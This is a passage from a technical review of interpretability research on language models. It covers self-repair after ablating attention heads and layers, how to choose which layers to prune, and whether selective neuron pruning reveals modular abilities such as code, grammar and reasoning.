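The best-known case of self-repair comes from GPT-2-small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced 26 attention heads that complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three of these heads, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. After knocking out these three heads, the researchers found that other heads, which they called backup name movers, started copying the name.

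Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how far backup heads compensate for the removal of the three name movers. Removing the name movers lowered the margin between the logits for "Mary" and "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the change in these heads had made up for part of the loss.

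The eight backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and Rushing and Nanda saw backup heads copying names in more general text, so these heads aren't quite the idle spares that the word "backup" suggests. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to copy the name. Both groups of heads seem to respond to the same signal, and the name movers, which come earlier, usually act on it first.

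### Compensation between layers

Whole sublayers show a similar effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-weight DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated one sublayer at a time and measured how the direct effects of all later sublayers changed.

In the examples studied, ablating an attention sublayer made one later attention sublayer contribute more to the answer, while the other attention sublayers barely changed. The late MLP sublayers, which lowered the top answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLP sublayers' share of the compensation grew with depth, and they accounted for almost all of it after ablations at layer 23.

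Rushing and Nanda extended the measurement to single heads and ordinary text, in models from several families including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. For the same head, self-repair could be almost absent on one token and so strong on another that ablating the head raised the correct logit.

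### Repair that needs no backup

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. A head's output usually points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges every remaining contribution. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the logit as

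$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_c .$$

If the original logit is 10, the head adds 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by $0.51-0.20=0.31$ instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda confirmed the effect in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no later component could compensate for a removed head. On the tokens where one such head mattered most, $S$ was larger than $S'$ 91% of the time under resample ablation and every time under zero ablation.

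Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, but they describe this as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and as a share of the repair in another, and they treat it as a rough guide. In later experiments, reported in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. Different measures may explain some of the gap. Rushing and Nanda followed a single logit, while Ahmad and colleagues followed the margin between two answers, which is usually smaller and so gains less from the same rescaling.

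Suppression accounts for another part of the compensation. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, the pair adds 0.3. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP sublayer account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons differed between prompts, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

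A backup and a suppressor can produce the same self-repair score. In the example of the head that adds 2.0, the missing 1.2 could come from a backup that contributes nothing until the head is gone, or from a suppressor that subtracts 1.2 while the head is present. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by removing the second component along with the head.

| Removed | Change in logit with a backup | Change in logit with a suppressor |
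|---|---|---|
| The head | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| The other component | 0 | +1.2 |
| Both | −2.0 | −0.8 |

### Why does self-repair arise?

One early suggestion was that dropout causes self-repair. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, which favours networks that can work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would have a similar effect, but they did not test this. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name mover increased as the model was fine-tuned on the name-copying task. The paper's proposed causes, dropout and a growing number of backup heads, also remain untested.

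Rushing and Nanda discuss a different idea, in which the residual stream holds a draft prediction and many layers each reduce its remaining error. If one head doesn't do its job, the error remains and a later head that can do the same job responds to it. In support, they found a head in GPT-2-medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input, as if the job were already done. But they report, from informal observation, that other components don't seem to make up for the loss of induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token.

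Ahmad and colleagues argue that ablation mostly exposes opposition that was there all along. They asked four chat models of 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied the strength $\lambda$ of their signal from 1 (intact) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). Over this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ followed roughly a straight line:

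$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

With $\mathrm{own}_r=0.2$ and $\gamma_r=-0.5$, the component lowers the correct verdict's margin by 0.3 in the intact model and raises it by 0.2 once the signal is gone. Someone who only deleted the neuron would see the component switch from harmful to helpful and might take it for a backup. If a component responded only when the signal disappeared, the line relating its effect to signal strength would bend. Straight lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variation depending on the model. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

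The same pattern held for seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2-small's name-copying circuit. This is good evidence against a special mechanism for making up for removed components in these cases, but it covers two narrow tasks, and in the chat models the experimenters chose components whose weights pointed to words for truth or falsehood. It also doesn't explain why training produces components that oppose a correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these components limit the model's confidence, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

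Gupta and colleagues, who had measured self-repair after rounding the weights of name-retrieving heads, propose that suppressors correct an overshoot. In the four smaller of six Pythia models, the margin for the right name rose above its final value in the middle of the network and then fell, while in the two largest it peaked at the output. Suppression was about 5% of the margin in the largest model, compared with 25% in the smallest.

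A model that suppresses less of a signal when intact has less of it to release when components are removed. Gupta and colleagues ablated enough retrieval heads to remove roughly the same direct contribution from each model. They then repeated the ablation while holding the main backup and suppressing heads at their original outputs.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with those heads held fixed |
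|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models lost nothing (a negative fall is a rise), while the three larger ones lost more than half of the removed contribution. The larger models still compensated in part, since holding the heads fixed made the damage worse. Frantar and Alistarh found that larger models generally tolerate scattered pruning better, but here every model lost a similar amount of one specific ability. Pruning that removes the heads behind one ability could therefore do more harm in a large model than tests on a small one suggest.

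### Removing several components together

A component can be active and specialised even if removing it has little effect. The name movers are highly specialised. In over 95% of Wang and colleagues' tests, a name mover's output placed the name it attended to among the top five predictions, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Yet removing all three reduced the margin by only 11% in Gong and colleagues' experiment. Removing them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

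If $\Delta(A)$ is the damage from removing a set of components $A$, the interaction between two components $a$ and $b$ is

$$I(a,b) = \Delta(\{a,b\}) - \Delta(\{a\}) - \Delta(\{b\}).$$

If two components are perfect duplicates, removing either one alone does no damage, so $I$ equals all the damage from removing both. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard estimate of one component's effect already includes such interactions, so a component whose role depends on others can seem to have no role or a larger one than it has.

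Gong and colleagues search for hidden backups by comparing each head's ablation effect before and after they remove a chosen set $R$:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \text{ removed after } R) - E(u \text{ removed alone}),$$

where $E$ measures the size of the change in the model's predictions. With the name movers as $R$, a known backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Ranking heads by their separate ablation effects achieved 60%, and guessing would achieve 50%. The method needs someone to choose $R$ first, and it worked less well elsewhere. Across twelve tests on several mechanisms, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the measured repair.

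Layers interact too. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, removed layers 5, 13 and 15 from GPT-2-medium one at a time, which raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. Removing all three raised it by 22.3%, more than the 18% that the separate increases would give if they compounded. An engineer who wants to delete $k$ layers therefore has to find the best set:

$$A^{*} = \arg\min_{|A|=k} \mathcal{L}(D;\ \text{model without } A),$$

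where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $D$ the sample data. There are about 28 million ways to choose 9 layers out of 32, so testing them all is impractical.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models*, compared seven search methods for choosing which layers to remove, using three models of 8 billion weights. They conclude that the search method usually changes average accuracy by 1–3 points, but their results include larger gaps. With nine layers removed from Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 53.3% when the layers were ranked once by their separate effects, and 60.1% when they were chosen one at a time and the effects were measured again after each deletion. With seven layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B, the single ranking did slightly better, at 62.5% against 61.0%.

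### Redundant by which test?

Kim and colleagues' main finding is that which layers are redundant depends on what the search is designed to preserve. When it minimised perplexity on web text, it mostly removed layers 9–12 and 22–26 of Llama-3-8B. When it maximised the gap between right and wrong answers to common-sense questions, it removed layers scattered through the network. Among the models pruned for perplexity, those with the lowest perplexity were often not the most accurate. The two searches used different texts as well as different goals, so the experiment can't separate the effects of text and goal.

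Garcia shows that two layers can be "equivalent" in more than one sense. The replacement test copies the weights of layer $j$ into the place of layer $i$, so $j$'s computation runs twice and $i$'s disappears. The interchange test swaps the two layers, so both still run, but at each other's depth. Garcia measures how much each change alters the model's predictions. Two layers that add different fixed vectors to the stream would pass the interchange test perfectly, because the sum stays the same, but would fail the replacement test.

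Garcia then used each test to choose layers for deletion and measured the rise in perplexity.

| Layers deleted | Test used to choose them | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Replacement | 48.1% | 39.1% |
| 3 | Interchange | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| 5 | Replacement | 116.5% | 84.7% |
| 5 | Interchange | 45.4% | 85.0% |

In Qwen3-8B, layers selected with the interchange test were much safer to delete than those selected with the replacement test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests worked equally well, although they led to different layers being deleted. The Qwen figures for interchange come from deletions within one cluster of similar layers. When the deletions were spread out, perplexity rose by 15.3% and 55.1%, still well below the figures for replacement.

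Measures based on the angle of the residual stream can give different results from both tests. In Garcia's experiment, deleting the three layers of Llama-3.1-8B with the lowest Block Influence raised perplexity by 490%, compared with 40% for three random layers. The lowest-scoring layers were 2, 3 and 5, whereas Gromov and colleagues' similar measure mostly selected deep layers. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that such similarity scores are poor predictors of the damage from deleting a layer.

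Interchange isn't a perfect guide to pruning either, since Lad and colleagues found that swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

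## Do different abilities rely on different neurons?

Different abilities rely on different neurons to some extent. Switching off a small set of neurons in a language model can damage its programming or its grammar far more than its other abilities. This separation is less clear when the abilities are similar, or when researchers remove more than the few neurons that matter most to each ability.

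Selective removal tests functional modularity directly by looking for components that one ability depends on and another doesn't. Ordinary pruning looks for components that can be removed without lowering scores on any test. A double dissociation, in which removing one set of neurons impairs only the first of two abilities and removing another set impairs only the second, shows that the model is modular with respect to those abilities. Failure to find one is harder to interpret, because the abilities may share neurons or the experimenter may have removed the wrong ones.

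### Removing programming and keeping English

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove programming from several models, including Meta's OPT, while keeping the ability to predict ordinary text. They ran each model on a dataset of program code and on the Pile, a large collection of general text from which they had filtered out most of the code. For each neuron $n$ they measured the average size of its activation $z$ (the number that the neuron outputs) over a dataset $D$:

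$$I(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}|z_n(d)| .$$

They then scored the neuron by the ratio

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon},$$

where $D_{\text{forget}}$ is the code, $D_{\text{retain}}$ is the general text and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6, so it is an early candidate for removal. One with 0.1 on code and 0.2 on text scores about 0.5.

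The removal proceeds in steps:

1. Score every remaining neuron on the two datasets.
2. Set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, 2% of the original number at a time.
3. Measure how often the model still predicts the right next token in code and in general text.
4. Return to the first step, until no neurons are left.

Rescoring the neurons at every step worked slightly better than choosing them all at the start. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected this, since self-repair can give other neurons a larger role after some are removed.

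In OPT-6.7B, pruning that lowered accuracy on code by about 80% lowered accuracy on general text by about 20%. Lighter pruning lowered accuracy by 35% on code and 5% on general text. The difference is larger when measured by perplexity, which could rise 64-fold on code while only doubling on general text.

Pochinkov had first tried the method in 2023, on OPT and on Galactica, Meta's model for scientific text, and had summarised each result in one number. The experimenter plots accuracy on general text along the horizontal axis and accuracy on code along the vertical one, both as shares of the unpruned model's accuracy. The model starts at the top right and ends at the bottom left, when all its neurons are gone. If every cut harms both abilities equally, the path between the two points is a straight diagonal. If the code disappears before the text suffers at all, the path drops straight down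 and then runs left along the bottom. Let $a$ be the area under the path, scaled so that the diagonal gives 1 and perfect separation gives 0 or 2. The separability is then

$$100\% \times |1-a| .$$

For example, suppose the path consists of two straight lines that meet where the model keeps 80% of its text accuracy and 20% of its code accuracy. Then $a=0.4$, and the separability is 60%.

| Abilities compared | Smaller models | Larger models |
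|---|---|---|
| Code and general text | 45–65% | 65–75% |
| Python and code in general | 0–20% | 20–35% |

The largest model here has only 6.7 billion weights. In the smallest models, targeted cuts separated Python from other code hardly better than random cuts did.

The area is a rough measure. It gives the later cuts, when the model has lost most of both abilities and nobody would use it, as much weight as the first few. It also doesn't correct for how random pruning performs. Next-token accuracy is another weak point, because a small change in it can accompany a large change in what a model can do. Unlike these flaws, the code left in the general text of the 2023 experiments made the two abilities look less separable than they were.

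The later experiments also compared MLP neurons with attention "neurons", the individual numbers that an attention head computes before writing to the residual stream. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between the fall in accuracy on code and the fall on general text.

| Neurons removed | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | RoBERTa-355M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 59.6 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
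| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 46.6 |

MLP neurons were the more specialised kind in every model except Pythia, the only one of the four trained without dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each ability over more neurons and so make abilities harder to separate, but they now suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised. The four models also differ in training data and design, so this comparison can't show that dropout was the cause.

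### What did the cut remove?

Code differs from prose in its brackets, indentation and keywords, and a neuron that responds to any of these will get a high score. A model that loses such neurons will predict code badly even if its ability to interpret programs is intact. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether their method removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle code's format.

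The same doubt applies to their experiment with toxic comments. They removed 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large, chosen for their activity on toxic text. The share of toxic outputs fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 18.0 to 18.5. However, the cut could have reduced toxicity by removing a small set of offensive words from the model's output.

*Modularity in Transformers* (2024) applies selective pruning to Mistral 7B and to an image classifier, and finds task-specific groups of neurons that overlap to varying degrees when the tasks are related. A randomly initialised model, used as a control, already showed some of the pattern of which neurons matter for which data. An untrained network has no abilities, so its pattern must come from the inputs and the architecture. Similar texts excite similar neurons even when the weights are random. A map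 of which neurons are active on which texts therefore reflects the similarity of the texts as well as any division of work the model has learned.

A stronger experiment would choose neurons by their effect on the answer rather than their activity, and use tasks with almost identical texts to compare.

### Sorting neurons into groups

Selective pruning requires researchers to specify the abilities first. Others have grouped the neurons of a trained model and then looked at what each group does. The best-known method is *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which turns an ordinary MLP sublayer into a mixture of experts after training.

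The conversion is possible because the output of an MLP sublayer is a sum over its neurons, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. If neuron $i$ reads the input $x$ through the weights $w_i$, applies the nonlinear function $\sigma$ and writes the vector $v_i$, then

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,v_i = \sum_{k}\;\sum_{i\in E_k}\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,v_i ,$$

where the sets $E_1, E_2, \dots$ divide the neurons into experts. Any division gives the same output as long as the model runs every expert. To find a useful one, Zhang and colleagues put neurons with similar input weights together, using a version of k-means clustering that keeps all groups the same size. Neurons with similar input weights tend to be active on the same inputs, so on any one token most groups are nearly silent. A small router then predicts which groups will be active, and the model skips the others.

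The converted models kept over 95% of their performance while using only 10–30% of their MLP weights on each input. An ordinary MLP sublayer therefore already behaves much like a mixture of experts, since each input needs only a small part of it. But an engineer can't safely delete the skipped neurons, because they are idle only on that input, like the attention heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed.

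It doesn't follow that the groups correspond to abilities, because they could just as well correspond to word types or sentence positions. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) examined this and found some experts with an unusually high share of neurons specialised in one function. Disturbing those experts significantly impaired the function in question, which is better evidence than activity alone. In Mistral 7B the match is uneven. *Modularity in Transformers* reports that the clusters agree more closely with task-specific neurons in the early and late layers than in the middle. (Whether experts specialise when a model has a router from the start of training is a separate question.)

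Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, group neurons from all layers together, and sort the texts at the same time. They start from a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each text, where the entry $A_{ij}$ is the average size of neuron $i$'s activation on text $j$, after adjustment for how active that neuron usually is. They then look for $K$ modules, each consisting of a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of texts $S_k$, that maximise the product

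$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum_k\sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k}A_{ij}}{\sum_k|U_k||S_k|}}_{\text{activity inside modules}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}}_{\text{balance of sizes}} .$$

The first factor is high if the neurons in a module are active on that module's own texts. The second stops the search from producing one huge module and many tiny ones. The algorithm moves each neuron to the module where it raises the product most, then does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

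In three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the resulting modules had recognisable topics such as programming, mathematics and writing. When the researchers asked for 20 modules instead of 10, the programming module split into one for analysing and debugging code and another for software and systems. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a new text's category from each module's average activity. With 15 modules in the 7B model, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 79.1% when it used modules found by ordinary k-means.

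This method is useful for finding candidates for ablation, but its results are weak evidence that the model is modular. It assigns every neuron to exactly one module and favours modules of equal size, so it would return separate modules even if every neuron in the network was used for every topic. Yu and colleagues adopt the one-module rule as a simplification to capture each neuron's main function. Their evidence also concerns which neurons are active together, and a neuron can be active on mathematical texts without influencing the answers.

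### Forty-six tasks in six large models

The most thorough test so far is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). Han, Andreas and colleagues select neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, then ablate them to check that effect. Their 46 tasks cover four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They test six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion weights each.

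Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers. In a grammar task, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". An arithmetic task might pair 86 + 15 with 86 + 16. Pairing prompts this way avoids much of the problem with comparing code and prose, because both prompts share most of what is typical of the task's texts, so it cancels out.

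To estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to the right answer, Han and colleagues use attribution patching. The score of neuron $i$ is

$$\big(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

where the two values of $z_i$ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts and $m$ is the margin between the logits of the two answers. The derivative is the amount by which the margin changes for a small change in the activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the alternative, and the derivative is 0.2, then swapping in the alternative value should lower the margin by about 0.4. This is only a straight-line estimate, but one pass through the model and back yields it for all the neurons at once. A neuron scores high only if it notices the difference between the prompts and also affects the answer.

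For each task, the researchers selected the top 0.1% of neurons, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain, which means that two such tasks share roughly 23% of their selected neurons. For tasks in different domains, it averaged 3.0%, or about 6% of selected neurons shared. A clustering algorithm that sorted the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

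They then tested whether the neurons selected for one task affected performance on a different task. While the model did the second task, they replaced those neurons' activations with their values on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points if the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points if they didn't.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Fall on other tasks in the domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
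|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Damaging the language neurons barely affected reasoning, and damaging the formal-reasoning neurons left the other domains mostly intact. This is a double dissociation, which layer-pruning experiments have not shown. The effect for social reasoning was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant.

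The neurons selected for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, and only the language neurons were also common in the early layers. Deleting a whole middle-to-late layer therefore removes neurons from every domain. This may be one reason why layer pruning rarely affects one ability without affecting others, even in a model with specialised neurons.

### Could the pattern come from the prompts?

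Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary and often a template. To check whether these similarities could produce the four groups, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of by neurons. The agreement with the four domains was 0.39 using SBERT, a model that measures how similar sentences are in meaning, and 0.12 using a simple count of shared words, compared with 0.78 using neurons. In a regression that included prompt similarity, belonging to the same domain still predicted higher neuron overlap, but the effect was only 0.14 when similarity was measured with SBERT, compared with 0.38–0.47 for the other measures. Similarity in meaning therefore explains part of the grouping but not all of it.

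As another control, they repeated the analysis on GPT-2-small, which can do most of the language tasks but fails at reasoning. It answered both prompts of a pair correctly 77% of the time on language and 3–9% of the time in the three reasoning domains, where guessing would give 25%. It scored below chance because it usually preferred the same answer for both prompts. Overlap in GPT-2 was 2.7 times as high within domains as between them, compared with about 4.4 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant, so a clear separation between kinds of reasoning appeared only in the models that can reason.

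GPT-2-small also has about 200 to 1,000 times fewer weights than the other models, so this control can't separate the effects of ability and size, and it doesn't replace the randomly initialised copy used in the Mistral experiments. Comparing versions of one large model from several points in its training would be better, since its size would stay the same while its abilities improved.

Another possibility is that the neurons specialise in kinds of answer. Han and colleagues computed the scores at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. All the arithmetic tasks end in a number, so neurons that help write numbers could be selected for every one of them. Asking for the same calculations with yes-or-no answers would show how much of the overlap remains.

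### How the result depends on the cut

The selected neurons make up a tiny share of the model, and the separation weakens as more are selected. The table gives the average overlap in all six models and the drops in accuracy in one of them, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Fall within domain | Fall in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
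| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Larger sets overlap more even when chosen at random, which explains some of this change. Two random sets of 0.1% would overlap by about 0.05%, and two random sets of 5% by about 2.6%. But the last two columns show a real trade-off. A small cut does little harm to other abilities but leaves most of the targeted ability in place, while a cut that removes most of the targeted ability also harms the others. Pochinkov and Schoots found the same trade-off with code and general text.

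The 3.0% overlap between domains is far below the overlap within them, but it is still about 60 times what randomly chosen sets of neurons would give. Tasks as different as arithmetic and judging emotions therefore share some of their most important neurons. Part of this overlap may arise because important neurons cluster in certain layers.

The damage depends heavily on the value that replaces a neuron's activation. Han and colleagues' main method inserts the activation from a prompt with a different answer, which pushes the model towards a specific mistake. This is an extreme case of what Li and Janson call spoofing. In Qwen2.5-32B, applying this method to formal-reasoning neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points. Replacing the activations with their average values lowered scores by 8.0 points, and setting them to zero lowered scores by 6.2. Tasks in other domains lost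 less than one point under either of these milder methods, so the damage was still selective.

The neurons can therefore be specialised and still partly redundant. They can strongly influence answers in their own domain, but the model still gets most of those answers right with the neurons switched off.

The experiment also covers only MLP neurons. Attention heads move information between tokens, which is necessary in every domain, so a model could use separate neurons for arithmetic and social reasoning but the same heads for both.

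### Low overlap within a domain

An overlap of 12.9% is relatively high, but it still means that two tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons. "The neurons for formal reasoning" are therefore several partly overlapping sets. The strict 0.1% cutoff somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a neuron just above it for one task may be just below it for another.

*Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) drew a more cautious conclusion from a similar pattern. The researchers compared formal tasks, which need only correct and fluent language, with functional tasks, such as reasoning and recalling facts. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can still do the task. Across five models and ten tasks, circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional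 tasks. But the formal circuits also overlapped little with one another, so the researchers found no single language network like the one in the human brain.

They then tested whether the circuit for one task could do another task. On this test, formal and functional tasks did separate, which suggests that formal tasks share some mechanisms even though their circuits have few parts in common. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern with more tasks and larger models. The neurons for their language tasks overlapped by only 9.9%, but that was ten times their overlap with other domains, and ablating the neurons for one language task damaged the others. The two groups disagree more about how much sharing a "language network" requires than about the measurements.

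The case for distributed skills is stronger in the work of Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. They had ChatGPT label the cognitive skills needed for questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. They then pruned three Llama-family models of about 7 billion weights separately for each dataset, and recorded how much of each weight matrix survived. From these two sets of data they estimated how strongly each skill $i$ depends on each matrix $k$:

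$$B_{ik} = \sum_j (\text{questions in dataset } j \text{ that need skill } i)\times(\text{importance of matrix } k \text{ for dataset } j).$$

Two matrices are strongly linked if they support the same skills. A standard algorithm then divides the matrices into communities whose members are strongly linked. Each community had its own mix of skills. But the groups of skills that relied on similar matrices did not match the categories of cognitive science, such as memory, language and social cognition.

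Bhandari and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on datasets matched to a community. Training only the matching matrices changed their weights more than any other option, but it didn't clearly improve accuracy over training an equal number of randomly chosen ones. Training all the matrices worked best. They conclude that skills are distributed across the model and depend on how its parts interact.

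This contradicts the neuron-level results less than it seems to. A weight matrix in an MLP sublayer serves thousands of neurons, and Han and colleagues found neurons for different domains in the same layers. A method that treats the matrix as one unit would identify a shared component where there may be two separate groups of neurons. The fine-tuning test is also indirect, because further training can build or strengthen a skill in many places, whether or not the original model used them for that skill. Still, the communities show that an engineer can't isolate these skills by choosing whole matrices.

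### Abilities that don't line up with neurons

Even a group of neurons may be the wrong unit. A layer's activations form a vector with one number for each neuron, and the network can represent something as a direction in that space, a pattern across many neurons. Suppose two neurons carry signals for two abilities along the directions

$$A=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,\,1), \qquad B=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,\,-1).$$

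The directions are perpendicular, so later layers can read either signal without interference from the other. But zeroing either neuron halves both signals, so every neuron-level cut harms A and B equally and the separability is zero. Removing the direction $A$ would erase the first ability and leave the second intact. The recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues trained also showed a clear double dissociation between directions and none between neurons.

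In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, where a feature is anything that the network keeps track of, such as the language of a text or an open bracket. Only two directions can be perpendicular in a space with two neurons, so three features have to share it, for example at angles of 120 degrees:

$$f_1=(1,0),\qquad f_2=\big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\qquad f_3=\big(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

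When $f_1$ is active, a later layer that measures $f_2$ gets $f_1\cdot f_2=-\tfrac12$ instead of 0. This interference is tolerable if the features are rarely active together, and the overlap lets the network represent an extra feature. Most features of text are rare, so a language model can benefit greatly from this arrangement. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a very large number of directions can be almost perpendicular to each other, and the interference between any two of them is much smaller than in this example.

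Superposition makes a clean removal impossible here. Zeroing the second neuron leaves $f_1$ untouched but turns $f_2$ and $f_3$ into the same vector, making them indistinguishable. Removing the direction $f_2$ works better, but it still removes a quarter of the signal from each of the other two. Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, as superposition predicts. A neuron-level test of such a model will find that unrelated abilities share neurons, and will understate how separate those abilities are in the model.

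Features probably line up with individual neurons more often in MLP layers than in other parts of the model, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and so somewhat favours this alignment. An attention head applies no such function to the values it passes on, so its features could lie along any set of directions equally well. This might explain why attention neurons were less specialised in three of the four models. Pochinkov and Schoots tested the idea by rotating the heads' internal axes before pruning, using singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding a matrix's main directions. The rotation made little difference, which may be because it found the wrong directions or because attention does work that code and prose both need.

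*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) studies small networks trained on skills that the experimenters defined. The networks learned many subtasks, each of which was to determine whether a particular subset of the input bits contained an odd or even number of ones, along with harder subtasks that combined the simpler ones. The trained networks had distributed representations, and their skills often did not correspond exactly to any prunable set of neurons. The paper draws the same conclusion about larger models, where pruning to isolate one skill tends to leave traces of others or damage the skill itself.

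Its remedy is to train the network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero. This concentrates the skill in fewer units and weakens the rest, so pruning works better. But the extra training changes how the network stores the skill, so being able to isolate the skill by pruning afterwards is not evidence that it had its own neurons before.

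## Are the connections of a trained network grouped into modules?

Connections are only weakly grouped into modules in the trained networks that researchers have measured. In many trained image classifiers, neurons form groups with stronger internal links than chance would produce, but most of the connection strength is still between groups. These groups match only roughly how the network divides its work. Few comparable measurements exist for language models, partly because it is unclear what should count as a connection in a transformer.

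### From a network to a graph

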